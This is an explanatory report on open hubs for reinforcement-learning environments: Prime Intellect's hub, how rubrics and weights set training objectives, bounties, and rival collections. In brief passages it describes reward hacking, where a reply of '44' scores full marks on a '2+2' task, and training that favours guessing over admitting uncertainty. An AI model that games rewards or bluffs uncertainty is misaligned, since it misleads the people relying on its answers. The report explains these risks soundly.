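# Community hubs for reinforcement-learning environments and who decides what models are trained towards

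## What is a reinforcement-learning environment, and how does it shape a model?

A reinforcement-learning environment for a language model consists of a set of tasks, the setting in which the model attempts them, and the rules that score each attempt. Developers use these environments to train models that can already produce fluent text. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a numerical score, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Since August 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and develops open-source training software, has run an Environments Hub where outsiders can publish their own environments.

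Scoring rules define what counts as a good response, so a collection of environments written by many people could bring many ideas of good behaviour into training. The decision could also still rest with the coordinator, the organisation that runs the training and chooses the environments. To tell which happens, we need to know what an environment's author writes and how the training software uses it.

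### The stages of training

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge amount of text. The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations and worked solutions.

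In reinforcement learning, a model doesn't need examples to imitate. It writes its own attempts, and training favours those that score higher. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a walkthrough by a community author on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traces the method's use in language models to OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, after which developers often used it to fit models to human preferences. In 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made clear that reinforcement learning could also improve reasoning. Much of this later work relies on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a result with a known solution.

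Prime Intellect's model went through all three stages. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team took a base model from Z.ai and ran two rounds of supervised fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning. The first round included 952,000 general chat examples alongside several million in mathematics, code, science and tool use. The second concentrated on tools and long tasks. For part of its data, the team used DeepSeek-R1 to generate examples from environments on the hub, then trained INTELLECT-3 to imitate them. An environment can therefore influence a model before its scores are used as rewards. The first-round chat examples came from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so INTELLECT-3 probably entered reinforcement learning with many of its conversational habits already in place.

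### The parts of an environment

Authors on the hub write their environments with `verifiers`, Prime Intellect's open-source library. The library's *Overview* lists three parts of an environment: a dataset of tasks, a harness and a rubric.

Each row of the dataset holds one task, with a prompt and whatever the scoring will need later, such as the right answer or a set of test cases. The harness runs the model, supplies tools, limits the number of turns and, for tasks that involve code, provides a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run programs safely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In a simple environment, this is a single reply. In a longer one, the harness passes the model a prompt, receives a reply, carries out any tool call in it, returns the result and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met. In the software-engineering environments that Senghaas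 and colleagues built, for example, the model receives a bug report for a real code repository, reads and edits files for up to 200 turns, and submits a fix. The repository's own tests determine the score.

The rubric contains one or more reward functions, each of which scores a finished attempt, typically between 0 and 1. The introductory example in Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the library's guide for authors, uses the question "What is 2+2?" and gives 1 if the character "4" appears anywhere in the reply and 0 if it does not. A reply of "44" would therefore score 1. The author meant to reward correct addition, but training uses the score the code returns. Gaps like this between intent and code make reward hacking possible, where a model earns reward in a way the author did not intend.

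When a rubric has several reward functions, it multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products. In the guide's example, one function checks for required keywords and has a weight of 1.0, while another gives higher scores to replies under 500 characters and has a weight of 0.1. If a function has a weight of zero, its score is logged but is not used in training. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for a separate environment library, also builds rewards from several criteria, and mentions a case in which code must compile, tests must pass and style "matters a bit".

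Simple code can't assess some qualities, so an environment's author can use a judge model, a second language model that reads the attempt and grades it. One sample instruction in Prime Intellect's guide reads: "Rate the writing quality of this response from 0-10." Some environments for apparently objective subjects, such as mathematics, also use judges. Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based mathematics checker rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they had a judge model re-examine every answer the checker had marked wrong.

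In July 2026, Prime Intellect announced *verifiers v1*, which splits the environment into a taskset (the tasks, their tools and their scoring), a harness (the program the model works inside) and a runtime (the machine on which everything executes). Any taskset can now run under any compatible harness, so an author who writes the tasks and scoring no longer has to choose the harness. The company has marked the earlier version as deprecated. Scoring still uses weighted reward functions, and "environment" in this report still means the whole package.

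### From scores to a training signal

A score of 0.7 carries no information about whether an attempt was good for that model on that task. Many training systems therefore compare attempts with one another. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, the rubric scores each of them, and the software subtracts the group's average from every score. The difference is the group-relative advantage. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with scores *S*:

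advantage of *i* = *S*ᵢ − (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_G) / *G*

An attempt's advantage is positive if it did better than the model's average on that task and negative if it did worse. The model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of an above-average attempt become more probable in that context and those of a below-average attempt become less probable. The adjustment grows with the size of the advantage. In the method that Senghaas and colleagues used, every token of an attempt has the same advantage, so even a clumsy step in a successful attempt becomes more probable. For each update, their run drew 256 tasks and made 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts in total.

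If all the attempts in a group receive the same score, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, whether it succeeded every time or failed every time. The Hugging Face walkthrough reports a test of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on an environment that asks for names in alphabetical order and gives partial credit for a nearly correct list. The model made three attempts at each of five tasks. On one task it scored 0.168, 0.544 and 0.503. The average is 0.405, so in training the advantages would have been −0.237, 0.139 and 0.098. On another task it scored 0.185 all three times. Those replies may have differed, but not in any way that changed the reward, so the model would have learned nothing from them in training. For the same reason, Senghaas and colleagues used a difficulty filter, a rule that drops tasks the model always solves or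 always fails.

The same subtraction determines what effect the weights in a rubric have. Suppose a model makes four attempts, A to D, at a question, and a rubric scores each for correctness and for hedging (acknowledging uncertainty). The rubric's author wants both. The table shows each attempt's advantage under two choices of weights.

| Attempt | Correct | Hedged | Advantage with correctness at 1 and hedging at 0.2 | Advantage with correctness at 0.2 and hedging at 1 |
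|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The average total score is 0.6 in both cases. Training always makes B, which is correct and hedged, more likely and D, which is neither, less likely. When correctness has the larger weight, training also makes A, the blunt right answer, more likely and C, the cautious wrong answer, less likely. When hedging has the larger weight, the effects on A and C are reversed. A's advantage is half the difference between the two weights, and C's is the negative of that, so with equal weights training would not change the likelihood of either. The tasks, attempts and two reward functions are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights determines the training objective.

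That person need not be the environment's author. According to Prime Intellect's current documentation, whoever configures a training run can override an environment's scoring without changing the author's code. They can swap one reward function for another of the same name, change its weight, or turn a score that the author only logged into a training signal. Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*, a guide to the new format, shows how to replace the judge model in the same way if the author has made that setting available. Prime Intellect's own web-research environment includes an optional penalty for redundant searches, and the team set it to zero for INTELLECT-3. The rule that converts scores into advantages is also on the trainer's side, and Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* describes it as programmable in the company's training software.

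Even with a large weight, a reward function can only select among behaviours that the model already shows at least occasionally. If none of the four attempts had hedged, the hedging function would have given each the same score, the subtraction would have cancelled that score, and no positive weight would have taught the model to hedge.

### Reward, skill and disposition

An environment's reward function is not enough to establish what a model trained on it has acquired. The skill the model gains can differ from what the function rewards, and that skill does not establish the model's disposition, which is how it tends to behave when no environment is scoring it.

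A model can fail to learn even when the reward is correct. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to produce a particular film quotation, giving a reward only when the exact words appeared. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at first, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Both models had the same, perfectly accurate reward, but Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever earned it, so nearly all its groups of attempts would have received only zeros. Clay and colleagues also report that a denser reward, which gives partial credit for coming close, can teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows at first. How an environment's author grades partial success can therefore matter as much as how they define success.

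Random rewards can also improve a model's skill. Earlier researchers had found that they raised the mathematics scores of models in the Qwen family. Clay and colleagues trace the effect to the choice of training tasks. If every task is mathematical and the model already leans towards right answers, it mostly samples right answers, so random rewards mostly strengthen those. With a broad range of tasks, random rewards instead made the model's output more erratic and its abilities worse. These experiments are deliberately small, several of them built around one quotation or one competition problem, and they do not measure how often large training runs behave this way. They do show that a rise in test scores is poor evidence that the model learned what the environment's author wrote.

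Environments shape a model's disposition less directly. If an environment gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, a model that is unsure gets 0 for admitting it and has some chance of 1 if it guesses. Training in that environment therefore favours guessing, even if the environment's author had no view about candour. Only testing can show whether the model will also guess when a user asks about the dose of a medicine, because the advantage formula applies to the training tasks and doesn't determine how the change will carry over to others. Habits from supervised fine-tuning also affect the result. Many training methods also penalise drifting far from the starting model. Clay and colleagues include this penalty in their standard formula, but the formula that Senghaas and colleagues give for INTELLECT-3 omits it.

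### Variety in tasks and variety in values

Environments can differ in the subjects and skills they cover and in what they count as good, and the word "diverse" tends to merge the two. INTELLECT-3 trained on six kinds of task at once: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software engineering. The logic environment alone contained 29 types of puzzle and game, from Sudoku to Minesweeper. But Senghaas and colleagues scored all six domains on correctness, so the mix was almost uniform in what it counted as good. People who disagree about politics, manners or the good life will still agree on whether a Sudoku is solved.

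Value diversity is variety in which responses environments reward when reasonable people disagree about what a good response is. For example, two authors could build environments with the same prompts, in which adults ask whether to lend a large sum to a relative. One rubric rewards a clear recommendation, while the other rewards laying out the considerations and leaving the choice to the person who asked. The pair has no task diversity, but the two environments push a model in opposite directions on how far it should steer someone's decision.

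The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A small bonus for short replies, like the one in Prime Intellect's sample rubric, adds a style preference to an environment that otherwise checks facts. Having many authors also doesn't guarantee many standards. The sample instruction to rate "writing quality" from 0 to 10 names no criteria, so the judge model has to apply criteria it learned in training. If a hundred contributors each wrote different essay topics but copied that instruction and kept the same judge, their environments would all reward nearly the same taste in prose.

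## How do environments get onto Prime Intellect's hub, and what do they reward?

Anyone with a Prime Intellect account can publish an environment on the company's hub without approval. The company has more say over which environments it pays people to write. In July 2026, its staff also released a very large collection of tasks they had packaged themselves. Most of the environments the company has publicly named reward a correct answer or working code, and few reward qualities on which reasonable people disagree.

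### Why Prime Intellect opened a hub

The hub opened to everyone on 27 August 2025. More than 30 researchers and companies, including Arcee AI and Groq, had contributed environments in a private trial the week before. In its launch post, *Environments Hub* (2025), Prime Intellect described a market in which start-ups built environments and sold them exclusively to a handful of large AI laboratories. It argued that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and private. The Decoder's news report, *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, also describes the aim as countering the major laboratories' closed systems.

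The research organisation Epoch AI reports that a growing number of start-ups specialise in environments, in fields such as software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance, and that they don't always know how their products are used after the sale. One founder told Epoch AI that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example solutions. On an open hub, users can at least read the code that computes the reward.

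The company also has a commercial interest in the hub. Environments written for its library run in its own training software, and the company promised in its launch post to connect that software to the computing power it rents out.

There was also a technical reason, which Prime Intellect points out in its documentation. Programmers often tie an environment to one training system, which makes it hard to use with another. The company also argues that a training environment and a test of a model's abilities are "basically the same thing", since both have the same parts, so the hub lists them together. Researchers may write a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) to measure a skill, and it can then become a package that someone else uses to train a model.

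### From code to listing

A contributor first needs an account, a username and the company's command-line tool, as Prime Intellect's *Getting Started* explains. One command then creates a folder with three files, according to the company's *Create & Upload Environment*. The first is a readme, which the hub displays on the environment's page. The second is a settings file, which lists the environment's version, description, tags and any other software it needs. The third is a Python file with a function called `load_environment`, which returns the finished environment to any program that calls it. Most of the contributor's work goes into this file, which brings together the tasks, harness and rubric.

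A second command uploads the package. The hub is a registry for Python packages, so other people can install an environment, along with the programs it depends on, much as they install any other Python software. The guide's example of a dependency is tau2-bench, a benchmark in a separate public code repository. A contributor who builds on a benchmark like that may only need to write a small amount of code to connect it to Prime Intellect's format.

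Each environment's address starts with the name of its owner, who can be a person or a team, as in `primeintellect/alphabet-sort`. To change an environment, the owner raises the version number and uploads it again. Older versions stay available, so someone who starts training with version 0.1.5 can keep that version's reward function even if the owner later rewrites it.

Every upload triggers an automatic check. According to Prime Intellect's *Environment Actions*, the system builds the environment in a fresh container (an isolated, standardised computer setup), installs the package and runs its tests. The hub attaches the result to that version, so people can see whether it passed before they use it. A guide on the documentation host Mintlify lists three steps: checking the code's style, loading the environment and running a small evaluation. In the guide's example, the model GPT-4.1-mini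 makes two attempts at each of five tasks. The environment's author can choose the model, the number of tasks and their difficulty.

Ten attempts can show that an environment runs and returns scores, but not whether it rewards anything worth learning. A rubric that rewarded flattery could pass as easily as one that rewarded correct arithmetic.

According to Prime Intellect's own guide, others can install an uploaded environment unless its owner marks it as private. The copies of the documentation on Mintlify conflict on this point. One gives private as the default, while Mintlify's *env push* gives public and listed in search results. Setting the option explicitly is safer for contributors with confidential tasks.

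Contributors can take all of these steps without anyone's permission, but they need the company's agreement if they want its money, a review by its staff or a place in one of its training runs. Adding an environment to a training run is technically easy. Senghaas and colleagues explain that an environment can go from the hub into the company's training software without changes to that software's code. The software can also merge many environments into one, using a label on each task to send it to the right scoring code. But someone on the training team still has to choose the environment.

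Contributors also depend on the company for the format of their environments. When Prime Intellect announced the new version of its library in July 2026, it froze the old code and ended active maintenance, and it intends to remove the old code altogether. After version 1.0.0, environments in the old format will still run on a user's own machine, but only with an older copy of the library. The company had already converted its internal environments, but outside authors have to convert their own or hope that someone else will. The library's creator, Brown (2026), still labelled it a beta in *verifiers 0.4.1* on 3 November 2026, so the cut-off had not yet arrived. The library has a permissive open-source licence, so anyone may copy the old code and maintain it.

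Fitting an existing project to the format can take some planning. The software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces one outsider's assessment, *Prime Intellect Environments Hub Compatibility*, of a set of reinforcement-learning environments for cybersecurity. The project's repository dates from 30 August 2025, three days after the hub's launch.

### What the company pays for

Prime Intellect launched the hub with a list of tasks it wanted people to build, some with cash bounties. The company was about to train a model called INTELLECT-3, and said it had chosen the tasks to help make it a leading open model for coding and for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It announced INTELLECT-3 on 26 November 2025, three months after the hub's launch. Contributors could reserve a task by sending the company an early draft or a design document. If the list gave no price for a task, they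 could ask for one, and the company would set it using its own scale of difficulty.

The launch post also invited applications from researchers with new ideas for environments. Successful applicants would receive computing power, a stipend and help from the company's research team. The company suggested subjects for these environments too, including code quality, the use of memory in long tasks, data science and creative writing. This scheme appears to be what the company later called its RL residency.

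In *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program*, published on 27 October 2025, Prime Intellect committed "hundreds of thousands" of dollars to grants for environments, many of them in the form of bounties. It also reported more than 500 applications for its residency. Anyone could attempt the smaller bounties, which the company meant for newcomers. It assigned each larger bounty to a builder whose application it had approved.

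| Route | Who proposes the task | Who has to agree | What the contributor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upload | The contributor | Nobody | No set payment |
| Open bounty | The company | The company, once the work is finished | $100 to $500 |
| Application-only bounty | The company or a sponsor | The company, before the work starts and again at the end | $1,000 to over $5,000 |
| Residency | The contributor, with suggestions from the company | The company, on application | A stipend, computing power and research support |

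To earn a bounty, a contributor submits a pull request, a proposed addition to a shared code repository. According to its *prime environments PR guidelines*, Prime Intellect pays only if the task comes from its spreadsheet and it merges the finished code. The standard evaluation command has to work without extra settings, and the contributor has to include sample outputs. If a submission has problems, the reviewers turn it back into a draft. Contributors may use AI coding tools, but they must check any important design choice themselves, understand "the original source in depth" and answer questions about anything odd in their code.

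This last rule assumes that there is an original source. Much of the bounty work does consist of converting existing material. The October post lists popular evaluation suites, reproductions of papers and links to other software as typical tasks. When an application-only bounty covers an established benchmark, the contributor has to reproduce certain models' known scores on it. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but it leaves the contributor little room to decide what counts as a good response. The benchmark's creators made that decision, and the company decided that the benchmark was worth converting.

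Sponsorship can give more people a say in what gets built. In October Prime Intellect invited other organisations to fund bounties and offered to match their tasks with suitable builders. It suggested that sponsors might want environments for a subject such as medicine or materials science, for training their own models, or "built around their tools". A software company could therefore pay for an environment in which models practise using its product. If a coordinator then trained a model on it, that model might become better with the product than with a rival's, even if every task had an objectively correct answer. Sponsored tasks are normally application-only, so Prime Intellect still approves the builder.

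The budget limited how much of the catalogue the company could steer with bounties. If "hundreds of thousands" meant $500,000 and all of it went on bounties, it would pay for 1,000 environments at $500 each, or 100 at $5,000. The company wanted thousands of environments, so many would have to come from sponsors, volunteers or people who wanted them for their own work, all of whom could write whatever they liked.

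### How fast the hub grew

By 27 October 2025, two months after the launch, Prime Intellect counted more than 400 environments and evaluations. In November 2026, its web page *Own Your Intelligence* advertised more than 2,500 "community environments". If both figures were up to date, the hub gained about 200 environments a month at first and about 170 a month over the following year. Both counts are rounded down, so the difference between these rates means little. Growth was fairly steady, and the larger bounty programme did not obviously speed it up.

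Far fewer of these environments had passed a human review. The October post reported more than 80 "reviewed implementations", about a fifth of the total at the time. The company did not define the term, but it probably refers to pull requests its reviewers had accepted. Most of the other environments would then have gone through only the automatic check. The later figure of 2,500 was reported without a reviewed share. To keep the share at a fifth, the company would have had to review about 420 more environments in a year.

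The totals also don't measure how much people use the environments. A newcomer's half-finished exercise and a large set of research tasks each count as one environment.

### The July 2026 task release

In July 2026 Prime Intellect announced in *Scaling Agentic RL* that it was releasing more than 365,000 "environments". This number counts individual tasks, which are grouped into 23 tasksets. Each taskset has its own scoring code, so the release contains 23 environments if they are counted the same way as in the figure of 2,500.

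| Subject | Tasksets | Tasks | Main source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | About 198,000 | The software's tests pass |
| Terminal use (working through typed commands) | 4 | About 28,600 | A test program accepts the result |
| Search | 8 | About 137,600 | The answer agrees with a reference, usually in a judge model's view |

Three tasksets supply just over half of the total. The largest is SWE-smith, with 83,519 tasks. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton built it by inserting bugs into working software and keeping the tests that caught them. The second, PaperSearchQA, has 59,907 biomedical questions, and the third, WideSeek, has 44,632 tasks that involve gathering facts from many web pages.

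Universities and companies such as Berkeley, ByteDance, Huawei, Nebius and OpenAI had already published the original tasks, each in a different format. Prime Intellect's team gave all 23 tasksets the same interface and kept each one's original scoring method. They also hid the tests and answers from the model until scoring time, and filtered broken tasks out of some of the tasksets. The headline total still includes some of the tasks they filtered out. For example, it includes 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, but only 6,275 of them load by default.

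The release looks like a move from open submission towards packages compiled by the company. Prime Intellect calls the 23 packages "first-party integrations", and its staff use them for the company's own training and evaluation. The company also stores about 135,000 prebuilt copies of the computer setups that the tasks need, next to the machines that run them. It believes no other sandbox provider hosts a larger collection. An individual contributor would struggle to match this, and anyone starting a large training run has good reason to prefer 23 maintained packages to a long list of separate uploads.

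But the hub has included converted benchmarks from the beginning. In 2025 Prime Intellect paid outsiders bounties to convert existing benchmarks, and in 2026 its own staff did the same kind of work on a larger scale. With the new version of the library, some conversions take only a few lines of code. Prime Intellect's example is Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks. The person converting it doesn't write a reward function, because the scoring comes with the original tasks.

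The number of environments submitted by the community also kept rising, and the July post ends with a request for readers to convert any taskset they find missing. The release is therefore better described as a second source of environments than as a replacement for the first. Nobody has published the number of tasks in the community's 2,500 environments, so we can't tell which source is larger.

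Customer projects are a third source of environments, according to the company's website. Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, built a benchmark on Prime Intellect's platform, along with 600 training tasks. The chip company NVIDIA and Prime Intellect built 2,500 tasks about long office workflows to train one of NVIDIA's models. (The hub also has 2,500 environments, by coincidence.) In such projects, the customer's business largely determines what counts as a good result.

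### What the named environments reward

The figure of 2,500 environments comes without a breakdown by subject or kind of reward. The best available evidence is a handful of lists and examples from August 2025 to July 2026. Only the July tasksets include numbers, and company staff selected them, so they are better evidence of what the company wants to train on than of what outsiders submit.

The early catalogue mixed school-like exercises, games and established benchmarks. The Hugging Face walkthrough of September 2025 describes AIME-25, which uses problems from a mathematics competition, and terminal-bench, which tests how well models work in a terminal. It also describes environments for reversing text and playing Wordle and the number puzzle 2048. By October, the company's list of subjects included automated AI research, control of web browsers, theorem proving, questions about specific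 academic subjects, and legal and financial tasks. The July release covers a narrower range of subjects with many more tasks in each.

The simplest rewards compare a reply with a stored answer. The example in the readme for Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* library gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The July announcement of the new library has a similar example with sums such as "What is 2 + 2?", where "4" scores 1 and "The answer is 4" scores 0. The looser check in the older guide would accept both replies. The stricter check also trains the model to leave out any explanation.

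Some environments give partial credit. In the name-sorting environment, `alphabet-sort`, the reward function measures how similar the model's list is to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. By default it then raises the result to the fourth power, a rule the author chose to emphasise precision. A similarity of 0.9 earns about 0.66, and a similarity of 0.5 earns about 0.06.

One group of WideSeek tasks asks for a complete table and scores it with a measure called F1, which balances two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are right, and recall is the share of the required entries that the model found:

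F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct table has 20 cells, and the model fills in 16 and gets 12 right. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.67. F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall. That may suit a table of football results, but someone compiling a list of a drug's side effects might mind a missing entry much more than a false one. Choosing a scoring rule can therefore involve judging which mistakes matter, even when nobody disputes the facts.

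**Passing tests.** Tests provide the reward for more than half of the tasks in the July release. Many of the problems in the software-engineering tasksets come from real projects. SWE-rebench-V2, for instance, draws on recent changes to public code in 20 programming languages and scores solutions with the tests that came with those changes. These tests mostly check that the software works, but some also require a particular error message or the name of an internal function, so a model can fix the bug and still score 0. In such cases, the programmers who wrote the original fix set the standard, though they wrote it for their own project and probably weren't thinking about training a model.

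**Judge models.** Prime Intellect mentions a judge model for five of the eight search tasksets, which together have about 90,000 tasks, or a quarter of the release. These judges check whether the answer is correct, not whether the reply is kind, fair or well written. In PaperSearchQA, the judge compares the model's reply with a list of acceptable answers. In DeepDive, a set of difficult web-research questions, it applies a strict check to the final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box. A judge of this kind has to decide, for example, whether "the United Kingdom" and "Britain" are the same answer.

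**Contested qualities.** These lists contain few rewards for qualities that people disagree about. The clearest example is in the launch post of August 2025, where Prime Intellect asked for environments that assess "high-quality creative writing and style adherence". A judge can partly check style adherence by comparing a text with the style described in the prompt, but whether creative writing is high-quality depends on taste. Prime Intellect also asked for general-purpose judge models that would criticise the steps of an attempt as well as its result. Such a judge would apply its own standard of good work to many kinds of task. These requests don't show that anyone delivered the environments.

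An environment can treat a contested judgement as if it had a known answer. The same post included a request for environments in which a model writes research plans, with "recent notable papers as golden targets". Researchers often disagree about which questions to study and how. If the reward measures how close a plan comes to a notable paper, it favours work that researchers have recently admired, and an original plan may score poorly.

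In the July release, the nearest equivalent is Senior SWE-Bench, a set of 50 tasks in which a model investigates problems and designs changes to large pieces of software. Its scoring combines ordinary tests with optional judge models that apply a rubric. Experienced programmers can disagree about good design, so the judges' scores may well favour one view over another. But the set makes up little more than one in 10,000 of the release's tasks.

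None of the lists includes an environment that rewards political balance, respect for a culture's norms or moral judgement. The lists cover only a small part of the catalogue, so such environments may exist among the 2,500, and private ones would not appear in any public list. Any that exist would be hard to find. Users can filter the hub by tag, author, popularity and date, but the tags that Mintlify's guide suggests, such as "multi-turn", "math", "benchmark" and "synthetic", describe a task's format, its use and the origin of its data. Someone looking for environments that reward cautious advice over blunt advice would have to search the descriptions for likely words, then read the reward functions and judge instructions one by one.

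## How do other environment collections divide control between contributors and owners?

Five other open collections take environments from outsiders: OpenEnv, OpenReward, NeMo Gym, Atropos and Reasoning Gym. Contributors can publish directly on OpenEnv and OpenReward, as they can on Prime Intellect's hub. The other three are shared code repositories, so a maintainer has to accept each addition. None of the five offers contributors a vote on a training mix, a veto over it or a guaranteed share of it.

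### The five collections

Hugging Face and the Meta team behind PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, launched OpenEnv in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes a technical standard for environments and a hub where developers can share them. By May 2026, Hugging Face's site had more than 4,000 community environments. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (2026), by Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face, calls this the largest catalogue. The site's OpenEnv page lists Wordle, Sudoku, a legal-reasoning simulation and a task about scheduling computer chips.

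OpenReward is a platform from General Reasoning, a company run by Ross Taylor, who used to lead Meta AI's reasoning team. It had more than 330 environments when its public beta opened in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *General Reasoning*. NeMo Gym is an open-source library from NVIDIA with more than 50 built-in environments. Atropos, from the AI developer Nous Research, has a separate folder for community work.

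*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 puzzle generators, each with code to check the answers, in subjects such as algebra, logic, graph theory and games. Each generator can produce a practically endless supply of new puzzles, and the user chooses how hard they are.

The table compares the five with Prime Intellect's hub.

| Collection | Who may publish | Who accepts | Who hosts | Who controls the technical standard | Contributors' say over use in training |
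|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's hub | Anyone with an account | Nobody, for ordinary uploads | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | None |
| OpenEnv | Anyone with a Hugging Face account | Nobody on the hub; maintainers for the main repository | Hugging Face, or the contributor | A committee of 11 organisations | None |
| OpenReward | Anyone who connects a GitHub repository | An automatic build, with no stated review | General Reasoning, or the contributor | General Reasoning | None, though self-hosters can withdraw |
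| NeMo Gym | Anyone may propose an addition | The repository's maintainers | NVIDIA's public repository | NVIDIA | None |
| Atropos | Anyone may propose an addition | Nous Research, after a code review | Nous Research's public repository | Nous Research | None |
| Reasoning Gym | Anyone may propose an addition | The repository's maintainers | The project's public repository | The project's maintainers | None |

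### Publishing directly or asking a maintainer

An OpenEnv contributor can upload an environment to Hugging Face with one command, either publicly or privately. Another command copies someone else's environment into the user's own account. A person who dislikes how an environment scores replies can therefore publish a rival version without the author's agreement. To add an environment to OpenEnv's main repository, a contributor must open an issue or submit a pull request, as they would for NeMo Gym.

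OpenReward leaves the code in the contributor's own GitHub repository. According to OpenReward's instructions, the platform builds and releases a new version each time the contributor changes the connected branch. The contributor can therefore rewrite a reward function without asking General Reasoning.

In a shared repository, even an environment's original author needs a maintainer's agreement to change it. NVIDIA invites people to contribute new environments and conversions of existing benchmarks to NeMo Gym, but asks them to discuss new features before writing them. It also warns that changes to how an environment behaves need careful thought, because they affect whether old and new results are comparable. This caution is sensible for a benchmark, but it gives the first version of a scoring rule an advantage over later ones.

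Nous Research does a basic code review before it adds an outsider's environment to the community folder, but Atropos' *Community Environments* warns that these environments may not yet have been rigorously tested on the company's computers. Ecosyste.ms' *NousResearch/atropos issues and pull requests* lists requests to integrate outsiders' work on Sanskrit poetry, weather and consumer behaviour. Nous Research's entry for BLEUBERI describes another contribution, which bases its reward for following instructions on how closely a reply's wording matches a reference (measured by BLEU), so whoever wrote the reference sets the standard for a good reply.

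Atropos also has an environment that rewards something more openly contested, the model's personality. Nous Research used it "to change the personality of the model" and released the results, which it called "interesting and weird personalities". The code is in the project's main folder rather than the community one. An open collection can evidently include environments that target a model's disposition, but here the collection's owner decided which personalities to try.

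Reasoning Gym calls itself "community-created", and people can suggest generators through GitHub or a Discord channel. The tracking site beam's *open-thought/reasoning-gym* page listed 36 contributors, but in August 2026 it showed no code changes for about four months. The collection has still spread widely, and its list of projects that build on it includes Prime Intellect's `verifiers` library, Atropos and NVIDIA's ProRL research. Another team produced *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, which offers parallel versions of the problems in several languages. The same puzzles can therefore appear in several collections, so adding up the catalogues would overstate their variety.

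### OpenEnv's committee and NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

Prime Intellect, General Reasoning, NVIDIA and Nous Research each control their own technical standard, whereas OpenEnv has a committee. An early list of its members in OpenEnv's *Release Notes* named Hugging Face, Meta's PyTorch team, Reflection and Unsloth. On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced a committee of nine, adding Prime Intellect, NVIDIA, Modal, Mercor and Fleet AI. The project's repository also moved from Meta's account to Hugging Face's. By August, OpenEnv also listed Microsoft and RadixArk, bringing the total to 11.

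The committee coordinates the project's direction, major technical decisions and releases. It works in public, and anyone can write or comment on a proposal. Neither the announcement nor the project's contribution guide explains how members vote, how an organisation joins or what happens when members disagree. All 11 seats belong to organisations, and none is reserved for the people who write environments. The committee has no authority over which environments a coordinator uses.

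Some of its members can also influence contributors with money. OpenEnv announced that Meta's PyTorch team, Hugging Face and Unsloth sponsored a contest for new environments with a prize pool of $10,000 in Hugging Face credits.

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the deal closes, NVIDIA will own the company that runs OpenEnv's hub and controls its repository. It will also have two of the 11 committee seats, its own and Hugging Face's, unless the committee changes its membership. NVIDIA already runs NeMo Gym, which does much the same job as OpenEnv.

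NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models, software and cloud services from other companies, and that nobody will need NVIDIA's chips to use it. The announcement doesn't mention OpenEnv or its committee. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interprets the purchase as an attempt to increase NVIDIA's control over the software that AI developers use. In late October, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so OpenEnv's hub has not changed owners yet.

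OpenEnv's licence limits what any new owner could do. SourcePulse's *OpenEnv by meta-pytorch* lists it as BSD 3-Clause, which generally allows commercial and closed-source use. If NVIDIA neglected the project, the other members could copy the code and continue without NVIDIA. Each environment is also a container, so it can run on other companies' machines. The hub's audience would be harder to move. The hub's owner can decide which environments visitors see first, which could affect what people train on even if the owner never rejected an upload.

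### Private sellers and the argument about large laboratories

Privately sold environments have no public listing. The buyer decides whether to accept an environment, and agrees the price and any exclusivity with the seller. Prime Intellect claims that start-ups sell exclusively to a few large laboratories, but it gives no seller's name, price or contract term, so we can't tell from it how common exclusivity is or how much a laboratory pays for it. Prime Intellect's own bounties are a poor guide to private prices because many of them pay for conversions of existing benchmarks.

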